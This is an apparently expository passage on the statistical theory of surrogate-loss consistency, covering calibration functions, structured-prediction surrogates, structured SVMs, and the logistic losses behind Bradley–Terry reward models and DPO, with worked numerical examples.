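# Surrogate-loss consistency: from discrete structured outputs to preference rankings, reward models and probability distributions

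## Surrogate losses and the meaning of consistency

A surrogate loss is a function that a machine-learning procedure minimises in place of the loss its developer cares about. The intended loss usually counts mistakes, such as misclassified images, wrongly tagged words or pairs of items in the wrong order. These counts are hard to minimise because they stay flat as a model's parameters change and then jump, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. For many model classes, exact minimisation is also computationally intractable. Developers therefore train on a surrogate that is smooth, or at least convex. The theory of surrogate-loss consistency studies when minimising the surrogate also minimises the intended loss. Statisticians worked out the two-label case in the early 2000s and later extended the theory to predictors that choose among finitely many structured outputs, such as sequences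 or rankings.

Suppose, for example, that a developer wants a language model that can tell the better of two responses to a prompt. Human raters compare responses in pairs, and the developer wants to minimise the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Training, however, minimises a logistic loss on the difference between the two responses' scores. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether reducing this kind of loss guarantees fewer misordered pairs.

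### Risk, excess risk and the decoder

The *task loss* $L(\hat y, y)$ measures how bad the output $\hat y$ is for the developer when the correct answer is $y$. Models usually compute a vector of real-valued scores $f(x)$, which a fixed rule called the *decoder* turns into an output. Examples of decoders include picking the highest-scoring label (argmax), sorting items by score, and taking the sign of a single number. The *surrogate loss* $\Phi(f(x), y)$ is computed directly from the scores, so it can be smooth where the task loss jumps.

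The *risk* of a model is its expected loss over the distribution that generates the data. In the notation of Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, slightly adapted, the two risks are

$$R_L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(\mathrm{dec}(f(x)), y)], \qquad R_\Phi(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\Phi(f(x), y)].$$

*Conditional risk* is the same average taken at one fixed input, over the labels that can accompany it. Labels are noisy, so one input can receive different labels. For example, two raters can disagree about the same pair of responses. *Excess risk* is risk minus the lowest attainable risk. A model with zero excess risk may still make many mistakes, because if raters split 70/30 on a pair, any fixed answer contradicts at least 30% of them.

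Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, give a clean statement of the central property. A surrogate is *Fisher consistent* for a task loss if, for every data distribution and every sequence of models $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

$$R_\Phi(f_n) \to R_\Phi^* \quad \text{implies} \quad R_L(f_n) \to R_L^*,$$

where the starred quantities are the lowest risks that any measurable function can reach, which in practice means any rule at all from inputs to scores. The definition covers every distribution because the developer does not know the true one.

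Theorists usually work one input at a time because checking whole distributions is awkward. A surrogate, together with its decoder, is *calibrated* if, for any label probabilities at an input, there is a positive gap between the minimum conditional surrogate risk and the risk of any scores that decode to a suboptimal output. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) summarises this as meaning that one cannot reach the optimal surrogate loss and still decode to a suboptimal prediction. Calibration is always necessary for consistency, and *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) notes that the two properties coincide in standard classification. Intuitively, this is because a model that can be any function can set its scores at each input separately.

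### Two labels, worked through

Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\eta$ be the probability of $+1$ at some input. The model outputs one number $s$ and the decoder takes its sign. The task loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The logistic surrogate is $\phi(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = ys$ is positive when the sign of the score agrees with the label. Averaging over the two labels gives the conditional surrogate risk

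$$C_\eta(s) = \eta \ln(1 + e^{-s}) + (1-\eta)\ln(1 + e^{s}).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(s) - \eta$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the logistic function, so the minimum is at $s^* = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If 70% of the labels at this input are $+1$, then $s^* = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Because $s^*$ is positive, the decoder outputs $+1$, which is wrong 30% of the time, the lowest possible error rate at this input.

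The conditional surrogate risk is about 0.611 at its minimum, $s = 0.85$, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, at $s = 0$. It keeps rising as the score goes negative, so any score whose risk is within 0.08 of the minimum has the right sign. At a 51/49 split this margin shrinks to about 0.0002, though a sign error there lowers accuracy by only two percentage points instead of forty. A calibration function describes this relation between task error and surrogate error in general, and its size determines how accurately a developer must minimise the surrogate.

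Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, settled the question for every non-negative surrogate of the form $\phi(ys)$. They proved that such a surrogate is Fisher consistent exactly when it is calibrated. For convex surrogates they also found a test that takes one line: **a convex $\phi$ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and $\phi'(0) < 0$.**

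The test works because the conditional surrogate risk has slope $(2\eta - 1)\phi'(0)$ at $s = 0$. When $+1$ is the more likely label, $2\eta - 1$ is positive and the slope is negative, so a small step to the right of zero lowers the risk. Because the risk is convex, no step to the left can lower it, so the minimum lies at a positive $s$. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the case where $-1$ is more likely.

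Bartlett and colleagues give a convex loss that is inconsistent because it is not differentiable at zero. The loss is $\phi(m) = e^{-2m}$ for $m \le 0$ and $\phi(m) = e^{-m}$ for $m > 0$. It is strictly convex and decreasing, but its slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$ at zero. At a 60/40 split in favour of $+1$, the conditional risk falls until $s$ reaches zero and rises immediately afterwards, so the minimiser is exactly zero. At 40/60 the minimiser is also zero. The two cases call for opposite labels but yield the same score, so no tie-breaking rule can be right in both. At 70/30 the minimiser is about 0.05, which gives the correct label, so a developer who tried the loss only on fairly clear-cut data would not notice the problem.

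The word "calibrated" has a second meaning that causes confusion. A forecaster's *probabilities* are calibrated if the events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A calibrated *surrogate* promises only the right decision after decoding. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, lists the minimisers of several common surrogates, and they show the difference:

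| Surrogate | $\phi(m)$ | Minimising score | At 70/30 | At 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $\frac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.42 | 2.30 |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | $2\eta-1$ | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | $\max(1-m, 0)$ | $\mathrm{sign}(2\eta-1)$ | 1 | 1 |

All four losses pass the slope test, so they are calibrated surrogates for the error count. With the logistic, exponential and squared losses, one can also invert the formula to recover $\eta$ from the score. This is impossible with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, because a narrow majority and near-unanimity both produce a score of 1. The hinge loss is therefore adequate when the developer needs only a label, but not when the developer needs a probability.

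### Structured outputs

Structured prediction means making several interrelated predictions at once, such as a grammatical tag for every word in a sentence. Osokin and colleagues name two features that distinguish it from two-label classification. The first is that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the natural size of the problem. Twenty yes/no labels allow about a million combinations, and ten documents allow 3.6 million orderings. The second is that some mistakes are worse than others. One wrong tag in a sentence is better than twenty, and the Hamming loss, the fraction of positions that are wrong, reflects this difference, while a right-or-wrong loss is the same in both cases.

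When the number of outputs is finite, a table of losses with one row for each true label and one column for each prediction fully describes the task loss. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, build a general theory on such tables and show that consistency reduces to calibration here too. Three of their examples show why a surrogate's consistency is always relative to a particular task loss. Suppose viewers rate a film one, two or three stars, with probabilities 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35.

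- If every wrong prediction costs 1, the best prediction is one star, with an expected cost of 0.55.
- If the cost is the distance in stars, the best prediction is two stars, at 0.80, against 0.90 for one star and 1.10 for three.
- If the predictor may also abstain at a cost of 0.5, with wrong predictions costing 1, it should abstain.

The right answer changes with the loss even though the data stay the same. A surrogate and decoder that reliably find the most likely rating are consistent for the plain error count but inconsistent for the other two losses.

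One remedy is to put the task loss into the decoder. Ciliberto, Rosasco and Rudi (2020), in *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings*, replace each label by a vector with a single 1 in that label's position and zeros elsewhere, and fit these vectors by least squares. Over all functions, the least-squares minimiser $g(x)$ is the vector of conditional label probabilities. The decoder then outputs the prediction with the lowest expected cost,

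$$\hat y(x) = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{y} g_y(x)\, L(z, y).$$

For the film, three decoders applied to the same fitted vector give all three correct answers. The method is consistent for any finite table of task losses, but Osokin and colleagues point out that the constants in its guarantee can grow exponentially with the size of the output.

Ciliberto and colleagues also broaden the term "structured prediction", which earlier writers had reserved for discrete outputs. They apply it to any output space that lacks the structure of a vector space, so that adding two valid outputs may not produce another valid output. This includes rankings, since the sum of two orderings is not an ordering, and probability distributions.

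### Learning scores from comparisons

A *reward model* is a learned function $r(x, y)$ that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a single number. Developers train reward models mostly on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade either on a scale. Raters sometimes rank more than two responses at a time. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into its 6 to 36 pairs.

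Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Lambert describes as the basis of the most common kind of reward model. It states that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

or, equivalently, that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference of the scores. Maximum likelihood then gives the training loss for a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

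$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

This is the logistic surrogate of the two-label case, with the difference between two rewards as the score $s$. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, the ideal difference is again 0.85. The corresponding task loss is 1 when a pair's scores contradict the rater and 0 otherwise.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing. A reward of 3 is meaningless without the reward of another response to the same prompt. The model also links the probabilities of different comparisons. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85, so the difference between A and C is about 1.69. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that raters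 prefer A to C 84% of the time, which may or may not be true of real raters.

In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is an intermediate product. The developer goes on to train a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, meaning the language model seen as a distribution over responses, to earn high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

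$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their derivation starts from the known solution of the maximisation above, $\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

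$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one takes the difference between two responses. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an objective that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

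Direct preference optimisation (DPO) thus uses the same logistic surrogate, with log-probability ratios scaled by $\beta$ as the rewards. The value of $\beta$ strongly affects the minimiser. At a 70/30 preference, the implicit rewards still differ by 0.85 at the minimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the preferred response against the other must then be $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800, times their value under the reference model.

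### Three gaps

There are three reasons a model with low training loss can still fail to do what its developer wants, and Fisher consistency concerns only one of them.

Fisher consistency guarantees that minimising the surrogate also minimises the task loss, but only for a particular combination of surrogate, decoder and task loss. For a single pair of responses, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues provides this guarantee. The logistic loss passes the slope test, so its minimiser puts the pair in the order that most raters prefer. The theorem does not directly cover a longer list, because it assumes that the developer can choose the score difference for each pair independently. In a list, each response has one score that is used in all its comparisons, so the differences cannot be chosen one pair at a time.

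**Consistency in restricted model classes.** The definition of consistency uses the lowest risks attainable by any measurable function. Bartlett and colleagues make this idealisation, and also assume unlimited data, to isolate the error due to the surrogate. A neural network of fixed size can represent only a much smaller class of functions, and Mohri and Zhong stress that classical consistency guarantees nothing about that class. They instead work with bounds that hold within a restricted class. The choice of class also matters when comparing RLHF with DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given infinite data and exact optimisation, the two reach equally good policies when the model classes contain the true reward and the best policy. If the classes do not contain both, the policies can differ in quality.

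Consistency takes the task loss as given. This is a strong assumption in preference learning because, as Lambert notes, developers collect comparisons precisely when they cannot write down a clear loss for the behaviour they want. The usual justification for representing preferences with a single number is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 utility theorem, which requires preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for human raters, whose preferences drift during labelling, change with the framing of the question and are sometimes cyclic. A task loss that counts misordered pairs also does not distinguish between reasons for disagreement. When raters split 70/30, a consistent method sides with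 the majority whether the minority clicked carelessly or needed a different answer.

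## How much surrogate accuracy a structured prediction task needs

Fisher consistency describes what happens when the surrogate risk reaches its minimum, which no training run achieves. Some surrogate excess risk remains after training, and the calibration function bounds how much task error it can allow. For structured outputs, this function can be so small that even a little surrogate excess risk allows a large task error, making a consistent surrogate useless in practice.

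### The calibration function

Fix one input. Let $q$ be the vector of label probabilities there and $f$ the vector of scores. Write $\delta_L(f,q)$ and $\delta_\Phi(f,q)$ for the conditional excess risks of the task loss and the surrogate. Osokin and colleagues define the calibration function as

$$H(\varepsilon) = \inf\,\{\delta_\Phi(f,q) \;:\; f \in \mathcal{F},\; q \in \Delta_k,\; \delta_L(f,q) \ge \varepsilon\}.$$

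Here $k$ is the number of possible outputs, $\Delta_k$ is the set of all probability distributions over them, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of score vectors the model may produce. The value $H(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest surrogate excess that can accompany a task excess of $\varepsilon$ or more, and it is $+\infty$ if no combination of scores and probabilities gives such a task excess. Large values are good because every mistake of at least that size then comes with a large excess in the training loss. With finitely many labels, a surrogate is calibrated exactly when $H(\varepsilon) > 0$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

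For the logistic loss on two labels, the margins calculated earlier for 70/30 and 51/49 splits are $H(0.4) \approx 0.08$ and $H(0.02) \approx 0.0002$, both close to $\varepsilon^2/2$. So a task error twenty times smaller requires a surrogate error about four hundred times smaller.

The definition covers one input at a time, and a developer observes only averages. Getting from one to the other takes a short argument. At every input $x$, the model's scores and the true label probabilities are one of the combinations over which the infimum runs, so

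$$H\big(\delta_L(f(x), q(x))\big) \le \delta_\Phi(f(x), q(x)).$$

Now choose a convex, non-decreasing function $\check H$ that nowhere exceeds $H$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Averaging over inputs then gives

$$\check H\big(R_L(f) - R_L^*\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\check H(\delta_L)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\Phi\big] \;=\; R_\Phi(f) - R_\Phi^*,$$

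where the starred risks are now the lowest that scores in $\mathcal{F}$ allow. **If the surrogate excess risk is below $\check H(\varepsilon)$, the task excess risk is below $\varepsilon$.**

The convexity of $H$ matters because errors can be spread evenly or bunched together. A model with an average task excess of 0.05 might lose 0.05 at every input, or 0.5 at a tenth of the inputs and nothing elsewhere. With $H(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2/2$, the even pattern implies a surrogate excess of at least 0.00125 and the bunched pattern at least 0.0125, so the threshold $H(0.05) = 0.00125$ is safe for both. If $H$ were concave, the bunched pattern could have a surrogate excess below $H(0.05)$, and the threshold would no longer guarantee a task excess below 0.05. Calibration functions are not always convex, or even continuous, but Osokin and colleagues use a result of Zhang's to show that this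 does little harm. With finitely many labels, if $H$ is positive away from zero, then so is the largest convex function below it.

### A surrogate for any finite task loss

Computing $H$ means solving an optimisation problem over all scores and all distributions, which is hard for most surrogates. Osokin and colleagues therefore study one that is simple enough to analyse completely, the *quadratic surrogate*:

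$$\Phi(f, y) = \frac{1}{2k} \sum_{c=1}^{k} \big(f_c + L(c, y)\big)^2.$$

The average of this over the labels is smallest when each score $f_c$ equals minus the expected task loss of output $c$. Argmax then picks the output with the lowest expected task loss. For the film from the previous section, with task loss equal to the distance in stars, the ideal scores are −0.90, −0.80 and −1.10, so the decoder outputs two stars. Ciliberto and colleagues put the task loss into the decoder, whereas here it is in the training targets. Minimising the two objectives exactly on the same data gives identical predictors, but the objectives behave differently under stochastic gradient descent, which is how one would train at scale.

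Provided that the allowed scores include the ideal ones, the surrogate excess at an input is just the squared distance from the ideal scores, divided by $2k$. Let $\ell_c$ be the expected cost of output $c$, and let $v = f + \ell$ be the vector of errors in the scores. Suppose output $i$ is the best one but the decoder picks $j$, which costs at least $\varepsilon$ more. Then $f_j \ge f_i$ and $\ell_j \ge \ell_i + \varepsilon$, so

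$$v_j - v_i \ge \varepsilon.$$

The shortest vector with this property has $v_j = \varepsilon/2$, $v_i = -\varepsilon/2$ and zeros everywhere else. Its squared length is $\varepsilon^2/2$, which gives

$$H(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}.$$

For the right-or-wrong loss, this is the exact value. The denominator contains $k$ because the surrogate averages over all outputs, while a wrong decision requires errors in the scores of only two, and with a million outputs, two bad scores barely change the average.

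The remedy is to rule out score vectors that can be wrong in only two places. Take $T$ yes/no labels, so that $k = 2^T$, and require the score of a combination to be a constant plus one contribution for each label set to "yes". A mistake in one label's contribution now shifts the scores of half of all combinations, and the surrogate registers it. The general bound of Osokin and colleagues expresses this through the projection $P_{\mathcal{F}}$ onto the space of allowed scores:

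$$H(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2k\,\max_{i \ne j} \|P_{\mathcal{F}}(e_i - e_j)\|^2},$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. To see why, note that the error vector $v$ itself lies in the allowed space, so $v_j - v_i$ is the inner product of $v$ with $P_{\mathcal{F}}(e_j - e_i)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $v$ must then be long whenever that projection is short. For the Hamming loss the squared length of the projection is at most $4T/2^T$. The factor $2^T$ cancels $k$, and $\varepsilon^2/8T$ remains.

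| Task loss | Allowed scores | $H(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong, $k$ outputs | Any | $\varepsilon^2/4k$ |
| Block: $b$ equal groups, cost 1 for the wrong group | Equal within each group | $\varepsilon^2/4b$ |
| Hamming, $T$ yes/no labels | Constant plus one term per label | $\varepsilon^2/8T$ |
| Block or Hamming | Any | Between $\varepsilon^2/4k$ and $\varepsilon^2/2k$ |

A task with 20 yes/no labels has $k = 2^{20}$, or about a million, possible combinations. Suppose a developer will accept $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or two more wrong labels per example than the best possible predictor. With the restricted scores, a surrogate excess below $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ is enough. With unrestricted scores, the threshold is at most about $4.8 \times 10^{-9}$, which is about 13,000 times smaller. When the loss is near 1, a difference that small is less than the rounding error of single-precision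 arithmetic.

Both versions are Fisher consistent, because consistency requires only that $H$ be positive, and a value as small as $4.8 \times 10^{-9}$ meets that condition. A consistency theorem alone is therefore a weak guarantee when the number of outputs is exponential. It rules out surrogates that fail in the limit but does not establish whether anyone could get close enough to the limit to benefit.

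The right-or-wrong loss can't be fixed this way because its loss table has full rank. The ideal score vectors span the whole $k$-dimensional space, so any linear restriction excludes some of them. Predicting the same 20 labels is therefore manageable if the developer counts wrong labels, but very hard in the worst case if the developer counts only fully correct combinations.

### From surrogate accuracy to training examples

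These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying a surrogate by 1,000 multiplies its calibration function by 1,000 without changing the learning problem. The factor $1/k$ in the quadratic surrogate is only a convention that keeps the loss at a scale of roughly 1. Osokin and colleagues remove the arbitrariness by linking $H$ to the speed of an actual algorithm.

They use averaged stochastic gradient descent. After $N$ steps its expected surrogate excess is at most $2DM/\sqrt{N}$, where $D$ bounds the size of the best parameters and $M$ bounds the size of the gradients. Requiring this to be below $\check H(\varepsilon)$ gives

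$$N > \frac{4 D^2 M^2}{\check H(\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Rescaling the surrogate multiplies $M$ and $\check H$ by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Each step uses one new training example, so $N$ examples are enough.

For the quadratic surrogate, $H$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so $N$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, and halving the tolerated task error multiplies the bound by sixteen. The gap in $H$ between restricted and unrestricted scores is also squared in $N$. In the 20-label case, a factor of 13,000 in $H$ becomes a factor of about 170 million in $N$, even with $D$ and $M$ unchanged. $D$ and $M$ change too, and their product grows like $k$ for the right-or-wrong loss, like $b$ for the block loss, and only like $T^3$ for the Hamming loss with restricted scores.

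This is an upper bound for one algorithm on the worst distribution, so it does not prove that a learner needs this many examples. The simplest distribution that attains $\varepsilon^2/4k$ may look artificial, because it puts all its probability on two outputs, and a learner that happened to start with the correct scores for the others would never have to update them. Osokin and colleagues give a second distribution that yields the same value but spreads a third of the probability over all the remaining outputs, so the learner cannot rely on that initialisation. Real data may still be much easier than either distribution.

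### Loss embeddings and the number of scores

The restriction to one contribution per label was not a lucky guess. It follows from the structure of the Hamming loss, and other task losses have structure that one can use in the same way. The loss-embedding approach, which Ciliberto and colleagues introduced with least squares, writes the cost of predicting $z$ when the truth is $y$ as an inner product,

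$$L(z, y) = \langle \psi(z), \varphi(y) \rangle + c.$$

When a loss can be written as $\langle \psi(z), \varphi(y) \rangle + c$, the expected loss of predicting $z$ depends on the label distribution only through the average $\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(y) \mid x]$. A model therefore only needs to learn $\mu$, and the decoder outputs the $z$ that minimises $\langle \psi(z), \mu(x) \rangle$. For example, the Hamming loss on $T$ yes/no labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$ has $\varphi(y) = y$, $\psi(z) = -z/(2T)$ and $c = 1/2$. With 20 labels, $\mu(x)$ is a list of 20 numbers, and the decoder takes the sign of each.

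The one-hot vectors of the previous section are also an embedding, which works for every finite loss but needs $k$ coordinates. Osokin and colleagues calculate that with this embedding, the constant in Ciliberto and colleagues' bound equals the spectral norm of the loss table, the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. For the Hamming loss this is $k/2$, or about 524,000 for 20 labels. The constant is exponential in the number of labels even though the Hamming loss is highly structured, because the embedding ignores that structure.

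Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, extend the approach beyond least squares. They require that the scores minimising the surrogate determine $\mu$ uniquely, through an invertible *link function* $t$. The surrogate excess risk then takes the form of a Bregman divergence,

$$\delta_\Phi(v, q) = h(\mu) - h(u) - \langle \mu - u, \nabla h(u) \rangle, \qquad u = t^{-1}(v),$$

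which is the gap between a convex function $h$ at the true average $\mu$ and its tangent drawn at the model's estimate $u$. For least squares the divergence is half the squared distance between the two, and for the logistic loss $h$ is the negative entropy. In both cases a small surrogate excess means that the estimate of $\mu$ is close to the truth. Since expected costs are linear in $\mu$, the estimated costs are close as well. The hinge loss does not fit, because its minimising score does not determine the probabilities.

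One trained model can serve several task losses if they share $\varphi$, since only the decoder contains $\psi$. Suppose an input has two yes/no labels, with probability 0.4 for (no, no), 0.3 for (yes, no) and 0.3 for (yes, yes). The most likely combination is (no, no), which has 0.9 wrong labels on average. But (yes, no) has only 0.7, because the first label is "yes" 60% of the time. The decoder should therefore output (no, no) if the task loss checks whether the whole combination is right, and (yes, no) if it counts wrong labels.

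This explains an apparent contradiction about conditional random fields, a standard model for label sequences trained with the log loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues include them among the methods their theory covers, but *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes them as inconsistent for the Hamming loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues decode with the task loss, while Mohri and Zhong use the usual rule of taking the highest-scoring sequence. As the two-label example illustrates, the most likely sequence may not minimise the number of wrong labels.

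Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the *convex calibration dimension* of a task loss as the smallest number of scores that a consistent convex surrogate can use. They showed that for the Hamming loss on $T$ yes/no labels it is at most $T$, which agrees with the 20 numbers of the embedding. The quadratic surrogate uses one more, for the constant. The dimension depends only on the task loss and measures only how many numbers the model has to output. The calibration function determines how accurately the model has to learn them.

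### When an inconsistent surrogate is the better choice

Consistency sometimes requires too many scores, and a developer might do better with fewer. For such cases, Osokin and colleagues call a surrogate *consistent up to level $\eta$* if $H(\varepsilon) > 0$ for every $\varepsilon > \eta$ and $H(\varepsilon)$ is finite for at least one such $\varepsilon$. Here $\eta$ is an amount of task error, not a label probability. Level zero is ordinary consistency. At a positive level, the surrogate can guarantee a task excess just above $\eta$ but no lower.

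Suppose a model must predict one of a million products, split evenly among ten departments. The loss is 1 for a product from the wrong department and 0.1 for the wrong product from the right department. The 0.1 loss gives the loss matrix full rank, so the consistency guarantee for the quadratic surrogate requires a million free scores. A developer could instead learn one score per department and always output the same product from the highest-scoring department. This method is inconsistent because it never learns which product is right, and its expected loss can be 0.1 higher than the best predictor's even with unlimited data.

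Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, found a bound that remains informative here. A simple version of it is

$$H(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{1}{2k}\left(\min_{i \ne j} \frac{\max(0,\, \varepsilon - \xi_{ij})}{\|P_{\mathcal{F}}(e_i - e_j)\|}\right)^{2}, \qquad \xi_{ij} = \big\|L^{\top}(I - P_{\mathcal{F}})(e_i - e_j)\big\|_\infty,$$

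The quantity $\xi_{ij}$ measures how much of the cost difference between outputs $i$ and $j$ the allowed scores cannot represent, at the true label where this amount is largest. If they can represent all of it, $\xi_{ij}$ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise the curve stays at zero at first and then rises, often much faster than the consistent method's curve.

Suppose the shop's developer accepts a task excess of 0.2. With ten scores, Struminsky and colleagues' formula for tree-shaped losses gives a threshold of about $5 \times 10^{-4}$. With a million scores, the exact calibration function of Osokin and colleagues gives about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is over 40,000 times stricter. If the developer instead requires a task excess of 0.05, the ten-score method cannot guarantee it at any surrogate accuracy, but the million-score method can, given enough data, because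 it is consistent.

(The two papers use slightly different yardsticks. Struminsky and colleagues compare a predictor with the best one of any kind, which puts the level at 0.1 here. Osokin and colleagues compare it with the best one that the restricted scores allow, which puts the level at 0.05 and leaves out the loss due to the restriction itself.)

Real catalogues have sub-departments and further divisions below them. Each extra layer lowers the level $\eta$ and increases the number of groups $b$, and the coefficient of the calibration function is at most $1/4b$. Extra layers therefore improve the final accuracy but slow the approach to it, so the right depth depends on how much data there is. Struminsky and colleagues also compute a level of about 0.08 for one ranking loss on five items with a single score per item. All these comparisons are between worst-case guarantees, and an inconsistent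 method may well reach the optimum on a particular distribution, as the next case shows.

### Why the structured SVM needs a majority label

The best-known inconsistent surrogate in this field is the structured support vector machine, or structured SVM, which extends the hinge loss to many outputs. Its loss is

$$\Phi(f, y) = \max_{y'}\,\big[L(y, y') + f_{y'}\big] - f_y.$$

The structured hinge loss is small only if the true output scores higher than every alternative by a margin at least as large as the task loss of predicting that alternative. The hinge loss is convex and never falls below the task loss, and for sequences an algorithm can compute the maximum in its definition without listing every output. However, minimising this upper bound need not minimise the task loss, because the gap between the two can be large.

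The film again makes a good test, with ratings split 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35 and a cost of 1 for every wrong prediction. If all three scores are equal, the structured SVM loss is 1 whatever the label. Now raise the score of one star, the correct prediction, by an amount $t$ between 0 and 1. The loss falls to $1 - t$ for the 45% of viewers who gave one star and rises to $1 + t$ for the other 55%, so the average is

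$$0.45\,(1 - t) + 0.55\,(1 + t) = 1 + 0.1\,t.$$

Raising the right answer's score increases the average surrogate loss. No other change brings the average below 1 either, so the minimum lies at equal scores, which give the decoder no way to choose between labels. The minimum would be the same if three stars were the most likely rating, with probability 0.45. In general, raising the most likely label's score by $t$ changes the average by $t(1 - 2q_{\max})$, which is negative only if that label has a probability above one half.

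This condition always holds for two labels, ties aside. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) points out that it is hard to satisfy when there are many outputs. Even if 20 labels are independent and each can be predicted with 95% certainty, the most likely combination has probability only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

*On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) proves that, for any task loss over more than two outputs, the structured SVM can be consistent only if the loss is a distance and any three outputs have a meeting point, an output that lies on a shortest route between each pair. The right-or-wrong loss fails this condition because all labels are at distance 1 from each other with nothing in between, so three labels have no meeting point. Squared distances also fail, and so does the Hamming loss on sequences whose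 positions each have three or more possible tags, which covers most grammatical tagging.

Distances between the nodes of a tree satisfy the meeting-point condition, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved that the structured SVM is consistent for them. Star ratings are the simplest case, a tree with no branches. If the task loss is the distance in stars, equal scores for the film give an average surrogate loss of 1.8, while the scores −1, 0 and −1 give 1.6 and decode to two stars, the right answer for that task loss. It is still unknown whether the meeting-point condition is always sufficient for consistency. Nowak-Vila and colleagues also showed that the structured SVM is consistent for any distance if every input has a label with probability at least one half. This helps to explain why structured SVMs often work well in practice despite being inconsistent in general, since many tagging and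 parsing tasks have labels that are nearly certain given the input. A developer cannot easily verify that every input has such a label, because the label probabilities are unknown.

Repairing the loss is possible at a computational price. One can rewrite the maximum over outputs as a maximum over probability distributions $q$ on outputs, and then replace the cost term by the lowest expected cost under $q$:

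$$\Phi(f, y) = \max_{q \in \Delta_k}\Big[\min_{z} \sum_{y'} q_{y'} L(z, y') + \sum_{y'} q_{y'} f_{y'}\Big] - f_y.$$

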